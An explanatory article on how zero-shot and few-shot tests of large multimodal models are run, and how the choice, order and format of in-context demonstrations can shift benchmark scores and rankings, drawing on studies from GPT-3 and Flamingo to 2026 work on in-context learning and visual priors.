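# Zero-shot and few-shot evaluation of large multimodal models, and how the choice of in-context examples biases results

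## What zero-shot and few-shot tests are

A large multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video or sound, as input alongside text. Researchers test such models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images and questions with known answers. The tester gives the model one image and one question at a time and compares its answer with the reference answer. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Some tasks need another measure. For image captions, testers often use CIDEr, which rewards overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

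The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. It always includes the test question and its image, together called the query, and usually an instruction that states the task. It may also include demonstrations, which are solved examples, each with an image, a question and the right answer. A zero-shot test has no demonstrations, while a few-shot test has a small number, usually 1 to 32, each counted as a "shot".

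Suppose a benchmark tests counting. A zero-shot prompt could look like this, with the words in parentheses standing for an actual picture:

```
Count the objects and answer with a number.

(photograph: five mugs on a shelf)
Question: How many mugs are there?
Answer:
```

With two demonstrations, the same query comes at the end of a longer prompt:

```
Count the objects and answer with a number.

(photograph: three apples in a bowl)
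Question: How many apples are there?
Answer: 3

(photograph: seven birds on a wire)
Question: How many birds are there?
Answer: 7

(photograph: five mugs on a shelf)
Question: How many mugs are there?
Answer:
```

The demonstrations show that the answer should be a single digit rather than a sentence, but they don't show how many mugs there are. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. In-context learning is any change in behaviour caused by the demonstrations alone.

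*GRIP* (2026), a paper on choosing demonstrations, defines the demonstration set *S* as *k* triples of image, question and answer. If a benchmark has *N* queries, the score is

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(\hat{a}_i(S),\, a_i\big)$$

where $\hat{a}_i(S)$ is the model's answer to query *i* when *S* precedes it, $a_i$ is the reference answer, and *c* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A zero-shot score is the case where *S* is empty. A few-shot score belongs to the model and to *S* together, and a tester who retrieves new demonstrations for each query has a different *S* in every term of the sum.

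### Origins in GPT-3 and Frozen

These settings come from research on text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. They tested it with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit in the prompt (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. For each test question, they drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training data. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On WebQuestions, another question set, the scores were 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data.

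"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, says zero-shot tests can be "unfairly hard", because even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know what the table should look like. But it also says that one-shot and sometimes zero-shot tests seem to give the fairest comparison with people, who often need only an instruction.

A year later, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) extended the method to images in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. To build their system, Frozen, they left a language model with 7 billion weights unchanged and trained a second network to turn each picture into vectors that the language model could process like words. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% with no demonstrations, 35.7% with one and 38.2% with four.

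They also trained a blind version with every image blacked out. Its score rose from 26.2% to 33.5% with a single demonstration, slightly more than the sighted version gained. Much of the early gain therefore probably came from the demonstration's text, which shows what sort of answer fits. Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to four didn't improve the blind version's score, but the sighted version gained another 2.5 points.

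### What a few-shot tester has to choose

Before running the first query, a few-shot tester must settle at least six things:

- The pool, which is the collection of solved examples that supplies the demonstrations. It is usually a part of the benchmark's training data, and it must not overlap with the queries.
- How to pick from the pool. The tester can draw at random, either once for the whole benchmark or afresh for each query, or can retrieve examples that resemble the query.
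- The number of demonstrations. Where the data allowed it, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers on a separate development set and kept the best.
- Their order. Two demonstrations have two possible orders, and eight have 40,320.
- The mix of answers. If both demonstrations in the counting prompt had the answer 3, the model might lean towards 3. In a yes-or-no task the tester has to decide how many of the demonstrations should say yes.
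- The answer format. "3", "three" and "There are three apples" are all correct, but the program that does the scoring may accept only one of them.

How far each of these moves a score is an empirical matter, and on some tasks the answer is several points or more.

### Retrieval by similarity

The best-known way to retrieve demonstrations is RICES, short for Retrieval-based In-Context Example Selection. The method goes back to Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*. GPT-3 could not take images, so they replaced each picture with a caption and asked their questions about the caption. To choose demonstrations they used CLIP, a network that turns both pictures and sentences into vectors in such a way that similar content gives vectors pointing in similar directions. The procedure runs as follows:

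1. Compute a CLIP vector for every image and every question in the pool.
2. Compute the same two vectors for the query.
3. For each pool example, measure the cosine similarity between its question and the query's question, and between the two images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Average the two similarities.
5. Put the *n* examples with the highest averages into the prompt.

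On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, 16 random demonstrations gave 42.0% and the full method gave 46.9%. The full method also ran several prompts per question and kept the answer with the highest probability, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to selection. Retrieving 16 demonstrations also requires a labelled pool much larger than 16, and Yang and colleagues used the phrase "strict" few-shot setting only for random selection.

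Later researchers simplified the method. In *Flamingo* (2022), a DeepMind paper on a multimodal model of that name, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues compared only the images, not the questions. They also placed the most similar example just before the query, because language models tend to give more weight to what came most recently (recency bias). *Emu* (2023) used the same approach, choosing from 5,000 random training examples for each dataset. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024) describes image-based RICES as a default way to choose multimodal demonstrations, and *TaskVICL* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

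When retrieval ignores the question, a photograph of a kitchen brings back the same other kitchens whether the query is about the number of mugs or the colour of the walls. *TaskVICL* tested this by asking two different questions about the same image. RICES retrieved identical pictures both times, whereas only 12% of the pictures retrieved by the paper's own method were common to both questions. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) raised the same objection and proposed combining image and text similarity. Text similarity alone did worse than random selection on VQAv2. "RICES" can mean either the original average or the image-only version, so readers can't tell from the name alone which demonstrations a model received.

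### Flamingo's protocol

Alayrac and colleagues tested Flamingo on 16 image and video benchmarks. They used five of them (COCO captions, VQAv2, OK-VQA and two video sets) to choose between designs during development. They kept the other eleven for the final evaluation, because a team that uses a benchmark to pick its design tends to overstate the model's performance on that benchmark.

For every few-shot benchmark, Alayrac and colleagues kept a support set of examples for demonstrations and a separate query set for test questions. The five development benchmarks had two such pairs, one for tuning and one for the reported score. On most tasks the support set held 2,048 examples. The demonstrations were in random order by default, and nearly all question-answering tasks shared one template ("Question: … Answer: …"). Alayrac and colleagues avoided tuning the wording for each benchmark, arguing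 that the labelled examples this requires are in effect additional, uncounted shots.

The largest Flamingo model, with 80 billion weights, had these scores on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | 0 shots | 4 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Questions about photographs | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 |
| COCO | Captions (CIDEr) | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 |
| VizWiz | Questions about photographs taken by blind people | 31.6 | 39.6 | 49.8 |
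| TextVQA | Questions about writing in images | 35.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 |
| HatefulMemes | Telling hateful memes from harmless ones | 46.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 |

VQAv2 and COCO were development benchmarks, so their scores may be somewhat inflated. The score on VizWiz, which was not a development benchmark, rose even more steeply than the score on VQAv2. In the 0-shot column, the prompts for most tasks still contained two examples with their images removed.

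Zero-shot and few-shot tests can rank the same models differently. On HatefulMemes, where guessing scores 50, the smallest Flamingo model scored 53.7 with no demonstrations and the largest scored 46.4. With four demonstrations, the smallest scored 53.6 and the largest 68.6. Alayrac and colleagues gave no error bars for any of these figures.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

GPT-3 and Flamingo were both base models, trained only to predict their data, mostly text and images from the web. A base model continues whatever text it receives. A plausible continuation of "How many mugs are there?" is an answer, but so is another question, as in a school worksheet. Demonstrations remove most of that ambiguity, so early testers relied on them.

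Another solution was instruction tuning, in which developers train a base model further on many tasks phrased as requests, each with the desired response. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this to a text model with 137 billion weights, using more than 60 datasets and writing ten instruction templates for each. They held out whole types of task so that the test tasks would be new to the model. For instance, the version they tested on logical inference between sentences had no inference data in its instruction tuning.

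The resulting model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Those counts use the template that scored best on development data, where available, so labelled examples still influenced the results. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

That limit on size did not last. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026), in *FewMMBench*, tested 26 open multimodal models on multiple-choice questions about images, and some of the models that did well without demonstrations had only 2 or 3 billion weights. They tested several models in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, among them these two:

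| Model | Version | 0 shots | 4 random shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | Base | 18.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | Instruction-tuned | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| xGen-MM | Base | 15.8 | 38.4 |
| xGen-MM | Instruction-tuned | 70.0 | 68.8 |

Each question had two to four options, so guessing would have scored at least 25%. Without demonstrations, both base models in the table fell below that. The more likely cause is the format of their answers, since poor vision cannot explain a score below the guessing rate. Dogan and colleagues used a pattern-matching program to find the chosen option in each output, and a base model that keeps writing may never state one in a form the program recognises. Four demonstrations largely fixed this for Qwen2-VL. The instruction-tuned versions did not have this problem, and demonstrations raised their scores by a few points or lowered them by one.

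This made zero-shot testing practical. A tester can state the task in a sentence and expect a usable answer, without having to collect examples or justify the choice of them. Testers still use few-shot tests for models that have only been pretrained, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports scores for a series of these models with one and with three demonstrations.

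Some evaluators now prefer zero-shot tests, or run them as a check, because a few-shot score depends partly on which examples the tester used. Others reply that a zero-shot test also involves hidden choices, such as the wording of the instruction, and misses abilities that examples bring out. Evaluators also disagree about what the examples do. According to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), it "remains contested" whether current models learn from the pictures in the examples at all.

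## The case for zero-shot testing as the standard

By the end of 2023, several well-known multimodal benchmarks were zero-shot. *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) follows seven of them in testing models zero-shot, including MMMU, which tests expert-level understanding across a broad range of tasks. It covers 45 models, 36 of them multimodal, on 16 datasets where the answer usually depends on both text and a picture. One task is to recognise sarcasm in a post whose words and photograph contradict each other.

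Yang, Wu and colleagues gave three reasons for testing without demonstrations. First, they argued that a zero-shot test measures a model's "intrinsic ability", since nobody has prepared the model for the task. Second, most multimodal models of the time were designed to take one image with one text, whereas a prompt with four demonstrations contains five images. Third, early trials of demonstrations on a few models had gone poorly. The team gave no figures for these trials and planned to look for better few-shot methods later.

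### Which of these reasons still hold

Most large multimodal models are no longer limited to one image per prompt. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a test called GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, or about 46 pages per task. Models that accept images receive the pages as pictures in a single message. Some providers still cap the number of images per request, so Artificial Analysis combines several pages into one picture for them. A model that can take 46 pages can also take five photographs in a prompt.

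Poor results in early few-shot trials were never a strong reason to make zero-shot testing the standard. If a model does badly with demonstrations, that is a finding about the model, and a benchmark without few-shot testing conceals it. The trials are also out of date. The instruction-tuned models that Dogan and colleagues tested in 2026 coped with four demonstrations, although most gained only a few points. A tester could reasonably decide that such small gains aren't worth the trouble, but that differs from the argument in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*.

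The argument from intrinsic ability doesn't depend on the year, but it is incomplete because "zero-shot" describes only the prompt. A model may have seen thousands of solved examples of the same task in training. At least five of the models in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL* had trained on ScienceQA, one of the test datasets. For the closed models, Yang, Wu and colleagues listed the overlap as unknown.

A model tested without in-context examples may still have been trained on similar tasks, which can affect its results. *LVLM-eHub* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models and also let users chat with two anonymous models at a time and vote for the better one. InstructBLIP, which was tuned on 13 question-answering datasets, had the highest average of the eight on tasks such as classifying images and counting objects, but came sixth in a ranking based on users' votes. Xu and colleagues concluded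 that it had overfitted to familiar tasks. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because users' questions differ from benchmark questions in other ways too.

### Fewer choices, and no need for a labelled pool

The best argument for zero-shot testing today is probably that its results are easier to compare. A few-shot tester has to choose demonstrations, and Flamingo's usual pool of 2,048 examples allows about 17.5 trillion ordered sets of four. Two laboratories that use different sets are running different tests. Agreeing on one set helps, but that set may suit one model better than another. A developer can also try several sets and publish only the best score. A zero-shot test uses no demonstrations, so the tester has none of these decisions to make or defend.

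In a zero-shot test, the tester still has to word the instruction. Yang, Wu and colleagues wrote ten instructions and, as one of their main measures, reported each model's highest accuracy among the ten on each dataset. Selecting the best result this way is also a form of tuning. But few-shot prompts usually contain an instruction as well, so a zero-shot test has one less thing to tune.

Zero-shot tests are also easier to extend to new tasks. Xu and colleagues used 47 benchmarks, ranging from reading words in photographs to planning a robot's actions. They chose zero-shot evaluation because it shows whether a model can generalise to new tasks without further training, and because it suits large-scale testing. A few-shot version would have needed a pool of solved examples for every benchmark and a defensible way to choose examples from each pool.

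Some tasks have no pool of examples to draw from. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA), which asks models to turn files such as blueprints and medical scans into reports, spreadsheets or slide decks. Each of its 200 tasks would take an experienced professional three to eight hours, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026). A demonstration would have to include the finished work, so producing four could take an expert several days.

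Demonstrations also lengthen the prompt. If each is about as long as the query, *k* demonstrations make the input about *k* + 1 times as long. This hardly matters for a question about one photograph, but four demonstrations would increase the average input for GDP.pdf from 46 pages to about 230. Artificial Analysis already lowers the resolution of page images when a document exceeds a model's limits, so the extra pages could make the tested document blurrier. The added cost is smaller when every prompt begins with the same demonstrations, because providers can store the processed text and usually charge less to reuse it. Demonstrations retrieved separately for each query lose most of this saving.

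Zero-shot prompts also resemble ordinary use. Someone who photographs a fuse box and asks which switch controls the kitchen doesn't first supply photos of four other fuse boxes with the answers. Artificial Analysis's rules call for "clear instructions without examples or demonstrations" on the similar grounds that this suits instruction-tuned and chat models. The argument is weaker for a company that processes thousands of similar invoices and can easily put a few solved ones in the prompt.

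### Zero-shot runs as a check

Evaluators who want few-shot results can still use a zero-shot run as a check. They test the models in both settings and see whether their conclusion survives. Suppose two models have the following scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 62 | 58 |
| Demonstration set 1 | 64 | 67 |
| Demonstration set 2 | 66 | 63 |

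A tester who used only set 1 would report that B is the better model. Model A leads in the other two rows, so B's lead depends on set 1, and the paper shouldn't present it as a general difference between the models.

The check needs the last row as well as the first, because without set 2 the tester would know only that the zero-shot and few-shot rankings differ. The reason might be that set 1 happens to suit B, or that B makes better use of demonstrations in general. The second is a real possibility, since on HatefulMemes the largest Flamingo model beat the smallest only when both had demonstrations. It would be wrong to dismiss that lead merely because it disappears in the zero-shot test. A zero-shot run can show that a conclusion depends on demonstrations, but testing whether it depends on particular ones requires more demonstration sets.

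*CONTEXTUAL* (Wadhawan, Bansal et al., 2024) reports both zero-shot and few-shot results, but its main results are all zero-shot. It contains 506 instructions about images. Each requires the model to connect printed words with the objects around them, for example to find the number of the boat that has certain round items hanging from it. GPT-4 judged each answer against a human-written reference and accepted 47.4% of answers from GPT-4V (OpenAI's multimodal model at the time), 40.2% from Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision and 69.6% from people.

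In an appendix, Wadhawan and colleagues gave three systems two, four and eight demonstrations, drawn at random from the benchmark, and tested them on the remaining questions. Gemini-Pro-Vision's acceptance rate fell by 5% with two demonstrations, then rose steadily up to eight. Idefics-9B, an open model, stopped improving after four. No system's score changed drastically, and Wadhawan and colleagues concluded that examples don't bring out this kind of reasoning. The few-shot runs served as a check on the zero-shot result, showing that the models didn't score far below people simply because they lacked examples. The runs didn't include GPT-4V, the best model, so they don't show whether examples would have helped it.

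The drop at two demonstrations is weaker evidence. When Wadhawan and colleagues compared GPT-4V with Gemini-Pro-Vision, a gap of 7.2 points gave a *p*-value of 0.035, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3.5% of the time. With the same spread, a gap of 5 points would give a *p*-value of about 0.14, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Two runs of one model probably agree more often than two different models do, which would lower the *p*-value somewhat. Even so, a tester who stopped at two demonstrations would have had only weak support for claiming that examples harm Gemini-Pro-Vision.

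Wadhawan and colleagues argue that few-shot tests are unstable, citing a 2023 study by Li, Wang and colleagues that evaluated GPT-4V on visual questions requiring outside knowledge. According to Wadhawan and colleagues' summary, models such as InstructBLIP lost significant accuracy when given four demonstrations, especially on questions that call for common sense. This is limited evidence about current models, because InstructBLIP dates from a period when most models expected a single image, and the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop. The drop also shows only that demonstrations can hurt accuracy. To show instability, a tester would have to use several different sets of four and find that the scores vary.

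### How visual tests work in late 2026

Recent visual tests of the strongest models mostly follow the zero-shot pattern:

| Test | Tasks | What the model receives | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | A question with ten answer options | None |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | A long document, as text and page images | None |
| VIALS-AA | 161 | A question about a scientific image, with tools for examining it | None described |
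| MKA | 200 | A prompt and 2 to 45 project files, with tools | None described |

Artificial Analysis runs all four, and its general rule against demonstrations applies across its evaluations. *VIALS-AA* (2026), its article on the scientific-image test, describes how several models handled a task about an image of a gel, which is used in laboratories to separate proteins by weight. GPT-6 Astra listed its working folder and found the image and an empty answer file, but no solved examples. It enlarged the image, looked at it again and gave the right answer.

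VIALS-AA also shows that removing demonstrations doesn't make a score stable. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and counts it as solved only if all three answers are correct. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each answered about three-quarters of the tasks correctly at least once, but only 45% and 63% correctly all three times. The tasks were the same in every run, so the variation came from the models' behaviour.

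*Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, describes a test that lets the model run code, view images and search the web over up to 250 turns. Another model grades the work against about 70 criteria per task. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 57%. It also came first in Google's technical report, as Rijo describes it, but with 73.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since Artificial Analysis bases its headline figure on the harder criteria alone. Two zero-shot scores on the same benchmark can therefore be far from comparable.

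Tools and long instructions also make "zero-shot" harder to define. A model with web access may find a worked example by itself. ITBench-AA, a text-only test in which models diagnose computer failures, comes from the same company whose rules exclude examples, yet its instructions include a short worked case showing which causes to list and which to leave out. The case illustrates one rule and isn't a complete solved task, but it partly serves as a demonstration.

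### When a model fails only on format

Critics can object that "intrinsic ability" has no clear meaning when a model knows the answer but gives it in the wrong form. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) found that GPT-4V could describe pictures well, but it tended to give long answers, and its zero-shot CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets were close to 0. For visual questions, the evaluators abandoned automatic scoring and graded 20 random answers per dataset by hand. They accepted 18 of 20 on OK-VQA and 17 of 20 on VizWiz. Samples this small leave wide margins (18 of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%), but these results are too high for a model that cannot interpret images. A few short example captions in the prompt might well have raised the CIDEr scores.

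Defenders of zero-shot testing can reply that the fault lies in the scoring, and that testers can fix it without demonstrations. The simplest remedy is to state the required format in the instruction, as Yang, Wu and colleagues did. For multiple-choice questions, Xu and colleagues also computed how likely the model was to produce each option, given the image, and took the most likely option as its answer, so the model didn't have to write one. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. It can also credit a model with an answer it would never have written.

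A more flexible grader is the usual solution for open-ended questions. *CONTEXTUAL* allows a direct comparison, because Wadhawan and colleagues scored the same 280 answers per system in several ways:

| System | Accepted by people (%) | Accepted by GPT-4 (%) | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 49.3 | 47.4 | 17.3 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 27.8 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| ShareGPT-4V-7B | 21.8 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
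| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.2 | 20.6 | 21.7 |

A flexible grader removes most of the format problem but introduces errors of its own. Rouge-L, which measures how far an answer's wording overlaps with the reference, ranked GPT-4V last of the four models, although people rated it the best by a wide margin. The GPT-4 judge, which was instructed to look for the reference answer inside long explanations, ranked the models in the right order with no change to their prompts. But it scored Gemini-Pro-Vision too high and reduced GPT-4V's lead from about 22 points to 7.

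With these remedies, "intrinsic ability" can be defined as the score a model gets when the instruction states the format and the grader accepts any equivalent answer. A model that still answers in the wrong form has failed to follow an instruction. Users also care about such failures, and testers can report them separately so that readers don't mistake them for errors of vision. The definition doesn't work for base models, which often fail on format alone. Epoch AI, a research group that uses zero-shot prompts in its text benchmarks, tests only the chat and instruction-tuned versions of models.

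## The case for testing with examples

Evaluators who favour few-shot tests give three arguments. Examples show a model what the task is and what an answer should look like. They also bring out abilities that zero-shot tests miss. Finally, learning from examples is itself an ability, which a test without examples can't measure. Each argument depends on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

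### Specifying the task and the answer format

The argument about format is close to decisive for base models. Dogan and colleagues showed that such a model can score below chance without demonstrations and recover most of the loss with four demonstrations.

The argument is weaker for instruction-tuned models, and some of the best evidence against it comes from researchers who want more few-shot testing. In *VL-ICL Bench*, Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) gave six models increasing numbers of demonstrations on VizWiz, COCO captions and MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. Most improved only slightly, and Zong and colleagues suspected that even these gains came from learning the expected answer format. Some VizWiz questions have the reference answer "unanswerable", so a model that writes "I don't know" scores nothing on them until demonstrations show it the expected word.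 On COCO, the models learned to write shorter captions.

To check, they repeated the evaluation with a language model as the judge, which accepted any equivalent answer and graded captions from 1 to 10. Zero-shot scores rose, and the benefit of demonstrations almost disappeared. Demonstrations do convey the format, but a flexible grader makes most of that help unnecessary. This also suggests that part of Flamingo's steep rise on VizWiz came from better-matched wording.

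Examples can still help a model that already knows the task. Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TwinICL*, built 38 tasks from rows of simple shapes. In one of them, the right answer for "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is the second shape, "heart". Every task has a text version, which lists the names of the shapes, and an image version, which shows them. On five of the tasks, Xue and colleagues tested two models with and without a statement of the rule. The average accuracies (%) were:

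| Prompt | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 100.0 | 81.0 | 97.6 | 45.4 |
| Rule and 16 inputs without answers | 100.0 | 65.8 | 97.0 | 54.6 |
| Rule and 16 demonstrations | 100.0 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 70.4 |
| 16 demonstrations, no rule | 67.8 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |

Adding 16 demonstrations to a prompt that stated the rule raised accuracy on images by 12 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 points for the Qwen model. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on the text version with the rule alone, so it could already apply the rule, and the demonstrations must have helped it deal with the pictures. Sixteen pictures without answers lowered its score, so the answers were essential. One possible reason is that the answer requires shape names, which appear in the text version but not in the pictures.

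The last row shows that examples are a poor substitute for an instruction. With 16 demonstrations and no stated rule, GPT-5.4 scored 22 points lower on images than it did with the rule and no demonstrations. Testers of instruction-tuned models should state the task in words and use demonstrations as a supplement. Xue and colleagues chose these five tasks because the models did much worse on images than on text, so the effects may be smaller on other tasks.

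### Abilities that a zero-shot test reports as missing

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five then-leading models on pictures of well-known animals with one extra leg. The models counted the legs correctly only 2% of the time, usually giving the normal number for the species. Yet the information was available, since a simple classifier could recover the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the output of the vision encoder, the part of a model that processes the picture.

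When a model answers that a three-legged peacock has two legs, it may be unable to count legs, or it may be able to count them but rely on what it learned about birds in training. A zero-shot score doesn't show which explanation is right. In October 2026, Kun Wang and colleagues at Princeton University published *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, which describes an experiment designed to find out. They reasoned that if a few solved examples with other animals correct the error, the model could already count legs.

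Wang and colleagues' benchmark has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is in relation to another. Of its 1,160 images, 650 are ordinary and 510 contradict a model's likely priors, like a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign. They used Gemini to edit images for the second group and to redraw or generate the ordinary ones, so that the two kinds wouldn't differ in style. Two annotators then answered the question for each image without knowing the intended answer. They rejected 426 of the 936 edited candidates because of a disagreement or a flaw in the picture.

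Wang and colleagues tested models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. For each task and number of demonstrations, they drew ten demonstration sets and used the same ten for every query. Each set contained every possible answer about equally often, so a model couldn't gain by favouring the most common one. The sets also mixed ordinary and edited images.

With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The questions and answer options were the same for both kinds of image, so if the demonstrations had taught only the answer format, scores should have improved on both.

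The 32B model started at 86.9% on ordinary images, which left less room for improvement than on edited ones, but this can't explain the whole difference. On the colour task, its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on edited images and fell from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary images. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on edited images.

The pattern extends to other model families, though the size of the gains is uncertain. These are the overall accuracies (%) on ordinary and edited images together:

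| Model | 0 shots | 16 shots | Reported gain | Gain recalculated from task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2 | 86.6 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9 | 79.6 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1 | 64.7 | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1 | 74.5 | 30.3 | 19.6 |

The last column uses the task scores in the paper's appendix, weighted by the number of images. This calculation should reproduce the reported averages, and it comes within about a point for Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL. But for the other three models, the task scores imply zero-shot averages 13 to 15 points higher than the reported ones, so the smaller gains are safer to quote.

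Qwen3.5 27B ranks last of the five models in zero-shot testing but third when all five are given examples. Zero-shot testing alone would have ranked it below two models that it clearly beats with examples.

Not all of this gain reveals an ability that training had suppressed. Nearly half of it came from the direction task, where Qwen3.5 27B's score rose from 28.3% to 72.8%. Simplified drawings for the same task use coloured markers to show which side of the object is the front. They have no familiar object and so no expected answer, yet the model's score on them rose from 15.0% to 99.9%. The model had probably misunderstood the question until it saw the demonstrations, which supports the argument about specifying the task.

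### How steady the gains are, and where they stop

The appendix also gives the standard deviation across the ten demonstration sets. For Qwen3-VL 32B with 16 demonstrations, it was 2.0 points on traffic signs and 14.6 on leg counting. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the model's answers, since most runs sampled each answer rather than always choosing the most likely words.

On leg counting, the model's average rose by 20.7 points, from 33.0% to 53.7%. The standard error of an average over ten sets is about $14.6/\sqrt{10} \approx 4.6$ points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to the choice of sets. A tester with only one set would have weaker evidence, because if the scores follow a bell curve, about one set in 13 would show no gain.

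Two of the five models in the table barely improved at counting legs. InternVL3.5 38B went from 30.0% to 30.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B went from 30.0% to 31.0%. They may be unable to count legs in these pictures, or 16 demonstrations may not have been enough to change their answers. Failing to improve with examples therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, even though improving is evidence that it already has one.

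Demonstrations can also hide an ability. Qwen3.5 4B counted circles in simple drawings with 95.0% accuracy with no examples but only 23.3% with 16, so an evaluator who ran only the few-shot test would have concluded that the model couldn't count. Wang and colleagues suggest that long prompts may be the cause, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can take up more than 100,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input.

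Demonstrations didn't reliably improve counting when the numbers were large. Wang and colleagues made 450 pictures of between 8 and 16 simple shapes, so that knowledge of animals couldn't interfere. Compared with zero-shot testing, sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy for some numbers but lowered it for others, such as 10 and 15. In the edited animal pictures, too, the gains were smaller for four or five legs. Wang and colleagues concluded that demonstrations can help a model use an ability it already has, but that a few demonstrations don't reliably strengthen a weak ability.

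### Evidence from inside the models

To see how the demonstrations worked, Wang and colleagues examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes an answer. Qwen3-VL turns each picture into 256 tokens, and they used software to find the words closest in meaning to each token. In the picture of the three-legged peacock, some tokens matched "peacock", which suggests the usual answer, and others matched "leg", which marks the evidence needed to count the legs.

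With 16 demonstrations, all four models in the study attended less to "peacock" tokens and more to "leg" tokens. In Qwen3-VL 32B, attention per token fell by 0.0029 for "peacock" tokens and rose by 0.0012 for "leg" tokens. These changes are large, since attention spread evenly over the picture would give each token about 0.0039.

A shift in attention could be a side effect, so they also intervened directly. They gave the model no demonstrations and blocked its answer from drawing on the "peacock" tokens. As a control, they blocked the same number of random tokens instead. These were the accuracies (%) on two of the tasks:

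| Model and task | 0 shots | Random tokens blocked | "Peacock" kind blocked | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, legs | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, colours | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B, legs | 40.9 | 36.5 | 58.8 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-4 31B, colours | 82.5 | 82.5 | 91.7 | 92.8 |

Blocking these tokens raised accuracy on all five tasks in both models, though by only 1.7 points for Gemma-4 on spatial relations. This is better evidence of a hidden ability than the few-shot scores, because the models improved with less information and without examples or hints about the task. They must already have been able to make some use of the visual evidence.

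### Whether the examples simply warn the model

In the main experiment, about half the demonstrations were edited images. Showing a model a five-legged dog might make it more likely to treat the next picture as odd too. The gain would then come from a warning that pictures may be altered, which a tester could give in one sentence without any examples.

Wang and colleagues put a statement such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the query. This lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's zero-shot accuracy on leg counting from 33.0% to 28.9%, but 16 demonstrations still raised it to 51.0%. Demonstrations can therefore outweigh a misleading sentence. Wang and colleagues did not test how well a helpful sentence, such as a plain warning, would work.

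Some of their other control experiments do bear on the objection. In each of these, Qwen3-VL 32B counted animals' legs after a different kind of demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy on animal legs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| 16 on counting animal legs | 54.4 |
| 16 on counting plain shapes | 43.5 |
| 16 on the colours of animals | 34.6 |
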